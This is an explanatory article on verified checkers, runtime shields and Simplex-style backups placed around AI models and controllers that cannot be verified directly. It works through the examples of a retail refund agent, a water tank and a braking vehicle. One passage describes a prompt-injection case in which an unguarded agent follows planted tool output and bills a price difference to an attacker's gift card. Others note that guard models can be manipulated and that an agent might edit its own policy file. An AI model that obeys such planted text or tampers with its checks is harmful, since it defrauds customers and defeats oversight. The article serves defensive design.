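# Verified checkers around entrenched AI models: shields, gatekeepers and the question of lock-in

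## What does it mean to put a verified checker around an AI model, and why not replace the model?

A verified checker is a program that stands between an AI model and whatever the model can act on. It allows, blocks or replaces each action the model proposes according to written rules, and its builders have proved mathematically that it applies those rules correctly. The model itself is unchanged. The idea comes from computer security and control engineering, which have long had to work with components nobody could fully trust. Researchers now build such checkers for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools.

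Customer service shows why someone might want a verified checker. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes new agents in Amazon's customer-service product. Suppose a retailer has used a similar agent for two years. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and sends a refund instruction to the payment system. It usually gets this right, but occasionally it refunds an order that belongs to somebody else or follows an instruction that a fraudster has planted in something it reads. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, in which an unguarded retail agent follows text injected into a tool's output and bills a price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer.

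The retailer can replace the model, try to prove the model safe, or leave the model alone and check what it does.

### Replacing the model

The retailer's staff have written prompts to suit this model, connected it to the order database and the payment system, and learned which of its answers need checking. If the firm replaced the model, staff would have to redo much of this work, and for a while they would face unfamiliar errors. The switching cost is the money, work and risk involved in moving from one system to another. If that cost keeps the firm with a system it would not choose if it were starting afresh, the situation is called lock-in, and the model is entrenched.

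Even if the retailer paid to replace the model, the replacement would be another large neural network. It might have a lower error rate, but the retailer would be no closer to a proof that the new model never issues a wrong refund.

### Verifying the model

Formal verification means proving that a system has some property for every input in a specified region. A test covers only the input somebody tried. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the problem for a neural network $f$, a set of admissible inputs $X$ and a desired property $\psi$ as

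$$\forall x \in X,\ \psi(f(x)).$$

In practice, a verifier searches for a counterexample, an $x$ in $X$ for which the property fails. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. This is possible in principle for neural networks because, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, a network follows a precise sequence of instructions, much as a program does.

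Large neural networks are hard to verify. For networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, verification is NP-complete, and a verifier that always reaches an answer may need time that grows exponentially with the network's size. Memory is also a constraint, because the leading verification method normally has to hold the network's weights and its own matrices on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights alone take about 4 gigabytes for one layer of 262,144 units with 4,096 inputs. Their technique for spreading the weights over two processors cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks, which helps but doesn't change the order of magnitude.

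Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the largest network in the field's annual competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The questions about it are narrow, such as whether changing certain pixels of a given picture can change the label. Language models use the transformer architecture, and the competition's benchmark for that architecture contains two image transformers of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's designers removed layers and attention heads because full-sized transformers were too hard to verify. By comparison, Sankar and colleagues ran their experiments on language models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, which they call compact. The smallest is more than ten thousand times the size of the competition's transformers.

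Ladner and colleagues include a language benchmark, but the network they test has about 4,000 parameters and sorts sentences that another model has already turned into short lists of numbers. The proof doesn't cover that other model. Overall, they judge that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

Verification is even harder when the inputs are free text, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), there are $10^{100}$ possible messages of twenty tokens. A verifier that looks inside the network can avoid trying every input by reasoning about many at once, but the tools that do this are the ones that scale poorly to large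 networks.

Even with faster verifiers, some rules would still be hard to prove in advance. "Refund an order only once, and only to the customer who placed it" is not a property of the model, because whether a refund obeys it depends on the order database and on what happened earlier. Sankar and colleagues therefore treat whether an action is well-formed and whether policy permits it as separate questions. To prove in advance that the model will obey the refund rule, the retailer would have to cover every message a customer might send and every state the database might be in, whereas checking one refund requires only the facts about that refund.

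### Checking the actions

The arrangement looks like this:

```
            proposed action              allowed action
   model  ------------------>  checker  ---------------->  world
     ^                          |   ^                        |
     |     refusal + reason     |   |     trusted state      |
     +--------------------------+   +------------------------+
```

The model proposes a refund as an ordinary tool call. The checker intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system, compares it with the rules and the relevant facts, and passes it on or blocks it.

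It needs a specification, a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. For the retailer a small one might read

$$\text{allow} \iff \text{owner}(\text{order}) = \text{customer} \ \wedge\ \text{refunded} + \text{amount} \le \text{paid} \ \wedge\ \text{confirmed},$$

where "confirmed" means that the customer has agreed to exactly this refund.

The checker needs facts that the model cannot forge. In LeanGuard, built by Sankar and colleagues, the host program takes a snapshot of the authoritative database for each call, and text in a tool's output never counts as evidence. An agent can't satisfy the confirmation rule by asserting that the customer has already agreed. For refunds, the present state and a record of past events are nearly enough, but other tasks require a forecast. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a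 delivery drone flying between buildings in the wind, where a move that is harmless now can put the drone in a position where a gust may force it into a wall. A checker for the drone needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment that can be used to prove safety. Reinforcement learning shields compute their safe moves from a world model, and the gatekeepers proposed by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also depend on one.

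The next component is a decision procedure, which turns the specification and facts into a verdict. LeanGuard's procedure allows a call only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation has run without error. Because of the last condition, a missing or garbled order record leads to a refusal rather than a permission.

Finally, the system needs a way to continue after a refusal. A drone in flight can't simply do nothing, so a shield may replace the unsafe action with a safe one. A refund agent has more time, but a refusal alone would still leave the customer waiting. In the gift-card example, LeanGuard refuses the call and returns the rules the call failed, along with a hint. The agent then asks the customer and reissues the call, which the checker allows.

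### What the proof is a proof of

A checker is far easier to verify than a model because it is short, ordinary code. The LeanGuard policies for three domains (retail, airline and telecom) total 583 lines. Sankar and colleagues wrote them in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to state and prove theorems.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so users don't have to trust whoever found it. A proof in this form is a proof certificate, which is evidence that a small trusted program can check, however it was produced. Factoring a large number is similar because finding the factors may take enormous effort, while multiplying them back together to check them takes almost none. An AI system could write the proof, and the user would still have to trust only the kernel.

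Neural network verification shows the risk of relying on tools without a verified checker. In the main track of the field's 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or left out a counterexample they should have supplied. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goals include requiring tools to produce proofs when they declare a property true.

Once the kernel accepts the proof, the retailer has a theorem that if LeanGuard returns "allow", the call satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. The theorem covers only the checker. To conclude that the agent cannot make a refund that the policy forbids, the retailer must also assume that the snapshot reflects the real database and that every consequential call passes through the checker. Sankar and colleagues state both assumptions openly. To conclude that the agent makes no bad refunds, the retailer must also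 assume that the policy is right. Sankar and colleagues drafted theirs with the help of a language model and corrected it by hand, and the proofs would not catch a mistake made at that stage. The specification gap is the difference between the specification and what people want, or between the world model and what the world does.

Much of *Agenra* (2026), a similar system with a verified core, lies outside the proof. The policy translation, database queries and compiler are assumed to be correct, and the surrounding Python code must carry out exactly the operation the core checked. The core could correctly approve a £20 refund, and a bug in the Python code could still send £200. Proving the checker's code correct is therefore one part of proving the wrapped system safe, and probably the easier part.

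### The reference monitor

Much of this was already clear in 1972, when Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out a plan for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a hostile program. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. The panel set three requirements for it, which carry over to the refund agent with little change:

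- It must always be invoked, a condition also known as complete mediation. If the agent can refund a customer through the checked tool but also has a general login to the payment database, the check achieves very little.
- It must be tamper-proof. An agent that can run commands on the machine where the policy file sits may be able to edit the policy.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Anderson's counterexample was an operating system of the day, GCOS III, which with its supporting software ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions.

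*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to agents that run shell commands. Its list of components that must be trusted suggests that smallness is now the hardest requirement to meet in full. The part that makes the decision is small, but the full list includes the Lean kernel, the operating system's kernel, the layer that traces system calls, a network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime.

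Anderson also warned that if a system's original design lacks security, there is "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". A checker around an existing agent is a retrofit. How far the warning applies seems to depend more on how the firm has connected the agent to its other systems than on the model. If the agent can act only through tool calls, and one host program handles all of them, the retailer can put the checker there. But if two years of shortcuts have given the agent other routes to the payment system, somebody must find and close them before any theorem about the checker gives much assurance.

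### Why not use another model as the guard?

An easier alternative is a guard model, a neural network trained to recognise harmful requests or actions. It needs no formal specification and can judge things nobody knows how to write a rule for, but it can only estimate how likely something is to be harmful. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Meta's Llama Guard 3, a widely known guard model, flagged 85 per cent of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9 per cent of acceptable cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted text to try to hijack an agent, it caught 54 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocked 10 per cent of acceptable cases. Meta had trained it to spot harmful content, which only partly prepared it to spot forbidden actions.

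A better guard model would make fewer mistakes, but it would provide the same kind of assurance. Sistla and colleagues note that language models used as monitors can also be manipulated by planted instructions, so one attack might defeat both the agent and its guard. Failed attacks would not prove that the guard is secure, either. Anderson wrote that when the "tiger teams" of his day failed to break into a computer system, its security remained unknown.

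Still, the verified checker covers only part of what an agent does. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a trade-off between broad coverage with weak enforcement and strong enforcement over a limited scope. LeanGuard's enforcement is strong, but it examines only tool calls, so an agent that wrongly promises a customer a refund in its written reply goes unchecked. A retailer that cares about such promises would also want a guard model, and would have to accept that the guard model's protection comes without a proof.

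With the checker in place, the retailer can keep using a model that it can neither cheaply replace nor verify. The checker's rules are about orders and refunds, so in principle they would also apply to the next model, which should make switching easier. But the firm has less reason to switch once its current model is safe enough to keep, and the checker must also be maintained. It is therefore unclear whether the checker removes the firm's dependence on the model or preserves it.

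## How does a shield work out which actions are safe?

A shield for a system like the delivery drone has to look ahead, unlike the refund checker. Before the system runs, a program works through a world model and finds every state from which the controller can still prevent an accident. At run time, the shield only has to make sure that the next action leads to one of those states.

### From circuits to learning agents

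Shields began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addressed circuits that engineers could not verify because the design was too complex or because another company had supplied it without the source code. Its example is a traffic light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons, neighbouring lights and the weather, but the safety rules are short. The two roads must never both have a green light, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. Bloem and colleagues proposed generating a small circuit, the shield, from these rules and attaching it to the controller's output.

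The shield must meet two requirements. The first is correctness, which means the combined system obeys the rules even when the controller does not. The second is minimum interference, which means the shield changes the output only when it must, and as little as possible. Without the second requirement, a shield could satisfy all three rules by always showing red to everybody. Some earlier enforcement methods stopped the system or waited for more information, but the shield can't do either, because a traffic light has to show something at every moment.

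Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They had to add a world model, because whether a car hits a wall depends on how the car moves, whereas the traffic light rules concern only the controller's own inputs and outputs. The model can be coarse, though. In one of their examples, a controller learns to heat a water tank using little energy. It has to learn from experience how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The shield doesn't need this information, because it can work out whether the tank might overflow from the range of possible inflows and outflows.

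### The safety game

The calculation treats control as a game between two players, the agent and its environment. In each turn the agent chooses an action, and then the environment chooses one of the outcomes that the world model permits. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. Treating the environment, such as the wind around a drone, as an opponent is a way to cover every possible outcome, however unlikely.

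Let $S$ be the set of states, $U$ the unsafe ones, and $T(s,a)$ the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm builds up a set $D$ of dangerous states, starting with the unsafe ones:

$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a,\ T(s,a) \cap D_i \neq \emptyset \,\}.$$

In words, each round adds the states where every action gives the environment a chance to move into a state that is already in the set. The first round finds states from which the environment can force an accident in one step, the second finds those where it needs two, and so on. Since the number of states is finite, a round eventually adds nothing and the algorithm stops. The states left over form the winning region $W$, and the shield's rule is

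$$\text{allow } a \text{ in } s \iff T(s,a) \subseteq W.$$

The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes stay inside the winning region. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, the time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the graph of states and transitions.

A dangerous state may look normal. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The state therefore has to include everything that affects what can happen next. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) point out that a car one metre from a wall is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. A shield whose world model recorded only positions would treat the two cars alike.

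### A water tank

This example adapts the water tank in Alshiekh and colleagues, using smaller numbers. The water level must stay between 1 and 9. In each step, an open valve adds 3 units and demand removes 1 or 2. The level therefore rises by 1 or 2 when the valve is open and falls by 1 or 2 when it is closed. To limit wear, once the controller opens the valve, it must stay open for two steps.

Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With $\mathsf{G}$ for "at every step" and $\mathsf{X}$ for "at the next step", the specification is

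$$\mathsf{G}(1 \le \text{level} \le 9)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{G}\big((\text{closed} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\mathsf{X}\,\text{open}\big).$$

Suppose the valve is closed and the level is 6. A checker that looks one step ahead finds that opening the valve takes the level to 7 or 8. Both are within the limits, so it allows the action. But the valve must then stay open for a second step, and if demand is low in both steps, the level reaches 10.

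The backward computation detects this. It starts with every state in which the level is below 1 or above 9. In the first round it adds two states, levels 8 and 9 with the valve committed to staying open for one more step, because the only available action in each may take the level to 10 or higher. The second round adds nothing. With the valve closed at level 6, opening it may lead to one of the newly added states, but keeping it closed leads to level 4 or 5, where the controller can continue safely. This state therefore belongs to the winning region, and the shield forbids only opening the valve there.

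| Level, with the valve closed | One-step check allows | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | opening | opening |
| 3 to 5 | either action | either action |
| 6 or 7 | either action | keeping it closed |
| 8 or 9 | keeping it closed | keeping it closed |

The controller may open the valve only at level 5 or lower, because opening it at 5 brings the tank to exactly 9 after two steps of low demand. At levels 1 and 2 the controller must open the valve, because high demand could otherwise drain the tank below 1.

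The original tank holds 100 litres, and its valve must keep each setting for three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues combined the specification with the model of the tank to get a game of 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. This limit follows from the capacity, the maximum inflow and the three-second rule, and was not written into the specification. An engineer who had to find every such limit by hand could easily miss one in a more complicated system.

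The state in this game must include how long the valve has been open as well as the water level. Cano and colleagues generalise this to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Checking a limit on acceleration requires comparing three successive positions. They prove that, in general, a shield for a limit of order $k$, where speed has order 1 and acceleration order 2, must remember the last $k$ positions.

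### Why the agent's inner workings do not matter

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in the winning region. Every state there has at least one allowed action, because the algorithm marks any state without one as dangerous. Every possible outcome of an allowed action is also in the winning region. So the system is still in the region after one step, and the same argument applies to every later step.

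This argument holds whether the agent is a well-trained neural network, a badly trained one, a random number generator or a program under an attacker's control. A shield can therefore succeed where verifying the network fails. The difficulty of computing a shield depends on the specification and the world model, so giving the network a thousand times as many parameters doesn't make the water tank's shield any harder to compute. Bloem and colleagues noted in 2015 that safety certification could also benefit, because an assessor would need to certify only the shield or the method that generated it, and the certificate would stay valid if the design changed.

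The guarantee assumes that the real environment stays within the model and that every action passes through the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that, given the model, their shield blocks no more than it has to. If it blocks an action, then in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, taking that action would create some chance of a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards.

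### Accepting some risk

A shield that guards against every possible outcome can be too strict. A delivery drone can't rule out a collision if other aircraft behave wildly enough, and a controller with sensors that might fail would have no allowed actions if its shield had to allow for them always failing. A probabilistic shield instead uses a world model with probabilities and permits actions whose risk is low enough.

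Koenighofer and colleagues call an action safe if the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps, after taking it, is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. To find that probability, let $x_k(s)$ be the lowest achievable chance of harm within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 for unsafe states. For all others, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

$$x_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{k-1}(s').$$

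The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s') \le \varepsilon$, where the action itself counts as the first of the $h$ steps. The shield looks only $h$ steps ahead because a small risk that recurs forever will almost certainly lead to harm eventually. An engineer might set $h$ to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

The threshold limits the risk of each decision, which is less than it may seem to promise. Koenighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions, a harmless one and one that carries a 10 per cent risk. The specification says that the chance of harm over four steps must not exceed 10 per cent. The agent proposes the risky action. The shield allows it, because if the agent takes the harmless action from then on, the total risk is exactly 10 per cent. Suppose nothing goes wrong. At the next step the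 calculation starts afresh from the present state, the earlier risk no longer counts, and the shield allows the risky action again. An agent that takes it four times has a total chance of harm of

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34,$$

or 34 per cent, even though the shield checked and approved every step.

The obvious repair is to keep an account of the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make a risk budget $q$ part of the state. When the agent takes an action, it must also assign a budget $q(s')$ to each state that may follow, subject to

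$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q \quad\text{and}\quad q(s') \ge \beta(s'),$$

where $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from $s'$. In the example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. The disaster state has a risk of 1, so taking the risky action uses up $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. That leaves nothing for the nine cases in ten where all goes well, and the agent must choose the harmless action from then on. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total probability of harm stays within the initial budget, both during training and afterwards.

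This is a real guarantee, but the agent has to choose budgets as well as actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues train their agent inside the shield. A model already in use outputs only an action, so it would need an additional component to manage its budget.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, asked what a shield can achieve if it sees only the agent's choices. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world model with states, actions and transition probabilities.) They prove that no such shield can always both keep the total risk within a limit and avoid interfering with any acceptable agent, unless the limit is zero or one. In their counterexample, a coin toss sends the agent left or right. On each side, one action is harmless and the other leads to certain disaster, and the limit on total risk is 50 per cent. An agent that would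 take the disastrous action on only one side is therefore acceptable, but one that would take it on both is not. If the coin sends the agent left and it proposes the disastrous action, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done on the right, which the shield never observes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent has to divide its risk budget between the two sides before the coin lands.

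Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that keep the total risk within the limit but block some acceptable behaviour. One such shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds risky choices that the agent has proposed, as long as even the worst agent it would then allow stays within the limit. In a simulated drone delivery task with a 20 per cent limit, a reward-seeking agent crashed 24 per cent of the time without a shield. A simple threshold shield let through everything the agent proposed, so the crash rate was still 24 per cent. A shield that tolerated no avoidable risk cut the crash rate to zero but accepted only 21 per cent of the agent's choices. The new shield cut the crash rate to 16 per cent and accepted 54 per cent of the choices. For an operator who has promised a regulator a figure for total risk, that seems a large improvement on the simple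 threshold.

### Offering a list or overriding the choice

A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from (pre-shielding) or let the agent propose an action and replace it if it is unsafe (post-shielding). The same winning region can be used for both.

With pre-shielding, the agent can use everything it has learned about the task to pick the best of the safe actions, but it must be able to accept a list of them. Koenighofer and colleagues note that several popular learning algorithms have versions that take a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, but adapting an algorithm that has no such version can be difficult.

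Post-shielding needs no cooperation from the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it works even after training, when the agent follows a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions). This makes it the natural choice for an entrenched model. But the shield has no information about which safe action would serve the task best, and the basic version picks an arbitrary one. If the agent can rank its preferred actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one, which preserves more of what the agent has learned.

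When a shield overrides an agent that is still learning, the training process can penalise the unsafe proposal or give it the reward that the replacement action earned. With either method, the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a robot had to visit two regions of a small grid while another robot circled the centre. It found the best route only when it ranked three actions instead of proposing one and received no penalties. Otherwise it settled on a worse route. In another test, a simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one.

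Overriding an agent's choices might be expected to upset its learning. Alshiekh and colleagues show that it need not, by treating the shield and the environment together as a single new environment. If that combination is itself a Markov decision process, then any algorithm that converges on such processes will converge with the shield in place. The argument has two conditions:

- The agent must be able to observe the shield's internal state as well as the environment's, except in simple cases where the shield has no memory. In the water tank, for example, it would need to know how long the valve has been open.
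- The shield's way of choosing replacements must not change over time. It may choose at random, but always with the same probabilities in the same situation.

The agent then converges on a good policy for the shielded environment, which may collect less reward than the best policy without a shield. The result also applies only to algorithms that already have a convergence proof, and deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, generally lacks one. The evidence for such agents is experimental. Koenighofer and colleagues found that a shielded drone agent learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time that an unshielded one needed, because it did not have to learn to avoid a hostile second drone. They also warn that a restrictive shield can slow learning by keeping the agent away from experiences it would have learned from. The safety guarantee holds in either case,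 since it doesn't depend on whether the agent learns.

### When the probabilities are unknown

A probabilistic shield needs transition probabilities, which engineers often don't have. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates them during training and recomputes the shield as the agent explores and the estimates improve. However, the shield limits which actions the agent can try, and the agent has to try actions to improve the estimates. A changing shield also breaks the second condition for convergence.

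*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a firmer guarantee. It uses a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, rather than a single estimate, and requires the agent to be safe under the worst of them. The set shrinks as samples accumulate, so the shield becomes less strict and the agent recovers more of its reward. The guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence, which seems about as much as one can ask when the model comes from data.

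Other methods do without a complete model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a second learned component, called a critic, to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that judged one step at a time, and the agent performed the task equally well. But a learned critic can be wrong. The formal guarantee of *ProSh* (2025), a similar method, depends on the critic's accuracy and is proved only for environments without randomness. The user therefore still has to trust a learned component, which the shield was supposed to avoid, although a critic that only estimates danger may be easier to test than the agent.

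### Partial observation and continuous states

So far we have assumed that the shield has exact information about the system's state, but real sensors can be wrong. Suppose the gauge on the small water tank may be off by 1 in either direction. When it reads 5, the true level may be 4, 5 or 6. Opening the valve is unsafe at 6, so the shield must forbid it. When the gauge reads 3, the level may be 2, where the valve must open, so the shield must require opening. The controller has a free choice only at a reading of 4, whereas with an exact gauge it had one at 3, 4 and 5. If the gauge may be off by 2, a reading of 4 could mean any level from 2 to 6. The valve must open at 2 and must not open at 6, so no action is safe based on that reading alone.

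Past readings can rule out some levels. The standard method therefore tracks the set of states the system might be in, given everything observed so far, and plays the safety game on these sets. The number of possible sets grows exponentially, since $n$ states form $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses the method despite this growth because it gives an absolute guarantee, and shows that it needs only the possible transitions, without their probabilities.

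Such absolute guarantees suit a sensor with a known maximum error. A neural network that interprets camera images may occasionally be wrong by any amount, so researchers have turned to probabilities. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) aims to bound the risk over a limited number of steps, since earlier shields for partial observation dealt only with safety that holds with probability 1 and forever. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) starts with a shield designed for perfect perception. It then works out a range of beliefs consistent with the observations, where each belief assigns probabilities to the possible states. It permits an action only if, under every belief in that range, the original shield would allow the action with at least a chosen probability. Uncertainty about the sensor's error rates widens the range, which makes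 the shield more cautious.

The backward computation needs finitely many states, but a continuous quantity, such as the level of a real tank, can take infinitely many values. The usual solution is to divide the range into cells and play the game on the cells. An action is allowed in a cell only if, from every point in it, all possible outcomes land in winning cells. With large cells, the shield blocks many safe actions, because an action that is unsafe from one point is blocked throughout the cell. Smaller cells are more precise, but their number grows quickly.

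Finding out which cells an action can reach may be very hard, especially for systems that mix smooth change with sudden switches, such as a ball that bounces or a thermostat that turns on. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that handles such systems automatically. It approximates the reachable cells by running simulations, and it stores the finished shield compactly as a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the state. The simulations make the tool practical but weaken the guarantee, because a finite number of runs may miss an outcome that a proof would have to include.

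### Goals that must happen eventually

Everything so far concerns safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. People also want controllers to achieve things, such as delivering a package or recharging a battery. A requirement that something good eventually happens is called a liveness property, and it is much harder for a shield to enforce.

If a drone hits a building, its flight record up to that moment proves that it broke the rule. But no finite record can prove that a drone will never deliver its package, because it might still do so later. A shield that enforces delivery therefore has no clear moment to step in. If it steps in early, it may override an agent that was about to deliver the package, and if it always waits, the package may never arrive.

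A shield can keep the goal within reach. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that allows exactly those transitions from which some strategy can still satisfy the whole specification. A drone with this shield couldn't drain its battery before the delivery. It could still recharge and circle forever, unless we assume something about the agent that prevents this. Koenighofer and colleagues mention one such assumption, that the agent sometimes picks actions at random and so eventually tries every permitted one. The guarantee then depends on how the agent behaves, unlike that of an ordinary safety shield.

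Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, found a way to enforce such goals without that assumption. Their shield works on the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. For actions that lead towards the goal, it counts how many times the agent has passed up the opportunity and raises their weight each time:

$$\text{new weight} = \text{original probability} + \gamma \times \text{missed opportunities}.$$

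The shield then rescales the weights into probabilities and removes any action whose probability has become negligible. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1 and a robot takes the turning to its charger only 1 per cent of the time. If it misses the turning ten times, the weight of that action rises to 1.01 and its probability to about 50 per cent. With further misses, the probabilities of the other actions become negligible, so the shield removes them and the robot has to turn.

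Anand and colleagues prove that the robot will meet its goal if it starts in the winning region. They also prove that, over any fixed number of steps, its behaviour can stay as close as desired to the original policy if $\gamma$ and the cut-off are small enough. They treat the policy as a black box and need to know only which transitions are possible, so the method could in principle be wrapped around an existing controller. They tested the method on a simulated robot on a grid.

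In practice, the two theorems imply a trade-off. A small $\gamma$ leaves the robot's behaviour almost unchanged for a long time, but the robot may then reach the charger very late. An operator who needs the robot to recharge within an hour should write that deadline into the specification. The deadline is a safety property, since a finite record can show that the robot missed it, and the ordinary backward computation can therefore enforce it. As the hour runs out, fewer actions leave enough time to reach the charger, and the shield blocks the rest.

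## Have checkers been fitted around existing controllers before?

Computing a shield in advance means finding every dangerous state, and an aircraft or a chemical plant usually has far too many states for that. Control engineers often rely instead on a simple backup controller that they trust, and let the untrusted controller act as long as the backup could still rescue the system. A Paris railway, the US Air Force and a Pentagon research programme have fitted checkers around drivers, pilots or software already in service. Their designs differ, but together they show roughly what a retrofit can achieve and what it depends on.

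### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design with a backup controller is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified it.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify. It may perform poorly, as long as it keeps the system safe.
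- The decision module watches the state of the system and decides which controller is in charge.

Sha (2008) illustrates the idea with a program that sorts lists using a new routine that is fast but may have bugs. The system checks each list the routine returns and, if the list is wrong, sorts it again with BubbleSort, a slow method that is easy to prove correct. The combined system is provably correct whatever the new component is, even a person sorting by hand. Sha calls this "using simplicity to control complexity", which was also the title of his 2001 paper on Simplex. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as a system with the safety of the simple algorithm and the features of the new one.

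Sorting is an easy case because a badly sorted list does no harm until somebody uses it. A vehicle is harder because it has momentum. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a one-step check may come too late, as it did for the water tank. The decision module has to switch to the backup while it can still recover.

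Suppose a vehicle is $d$ metres from an obstacle and moving towards it at speed $v$. The backup controller brakes at a rate $b$, so it needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. The decision module runs every $\tau$ seconds, and between checks the advanced controller might accelerate at a rate of up to $a$. The module can leave the advanced controller in charge only if

$$d \ \ge\ v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

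The first two terms are the distance the vehicle might cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 20 metres per second, with $b = 5$, $a = 2$ and a check every half second, the right-hand side comes to about 54 metres. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the module must switch to the backup now, even though the backup could stop the vehicle with 10 metres to spare, because after another half second of acceleration the vehicle would need 44 metres to stop and have less than 40.

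The states that pass this test lie inside the winning region that a shield would compute, but they may not fill it. A backup that could also steer around the obstacle could recover from more states, so the module could leave the advanced controller in charge for longer. The test also depends on the world model. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that Simplex may fail after physical damage, because the damage can change how the system moves. If the vehicle's brakes are worn, the true $b$ is lower than the value in the formula, and the module will switch too late.

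### Replacing software while the plant runs

Simplex was originally meant to make control software easier to replace. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, were worried about factories and weapons systems that kept outdated software because changing it was too risky. In one anecdote, a research department found a way to improve a product's yield and quality, and showed in a pilot plant that it worked. The improvement needed only a minor change to the factory's control software. But the technician who had written that software had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager persuaded management not to install the improvement.

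Engineers usually made such systems reliable by running copies of the software on several computers and following the majority. This doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade one copy out of three, the other two outvote it, however good the new version is. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the system follows the faulty copies. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox.

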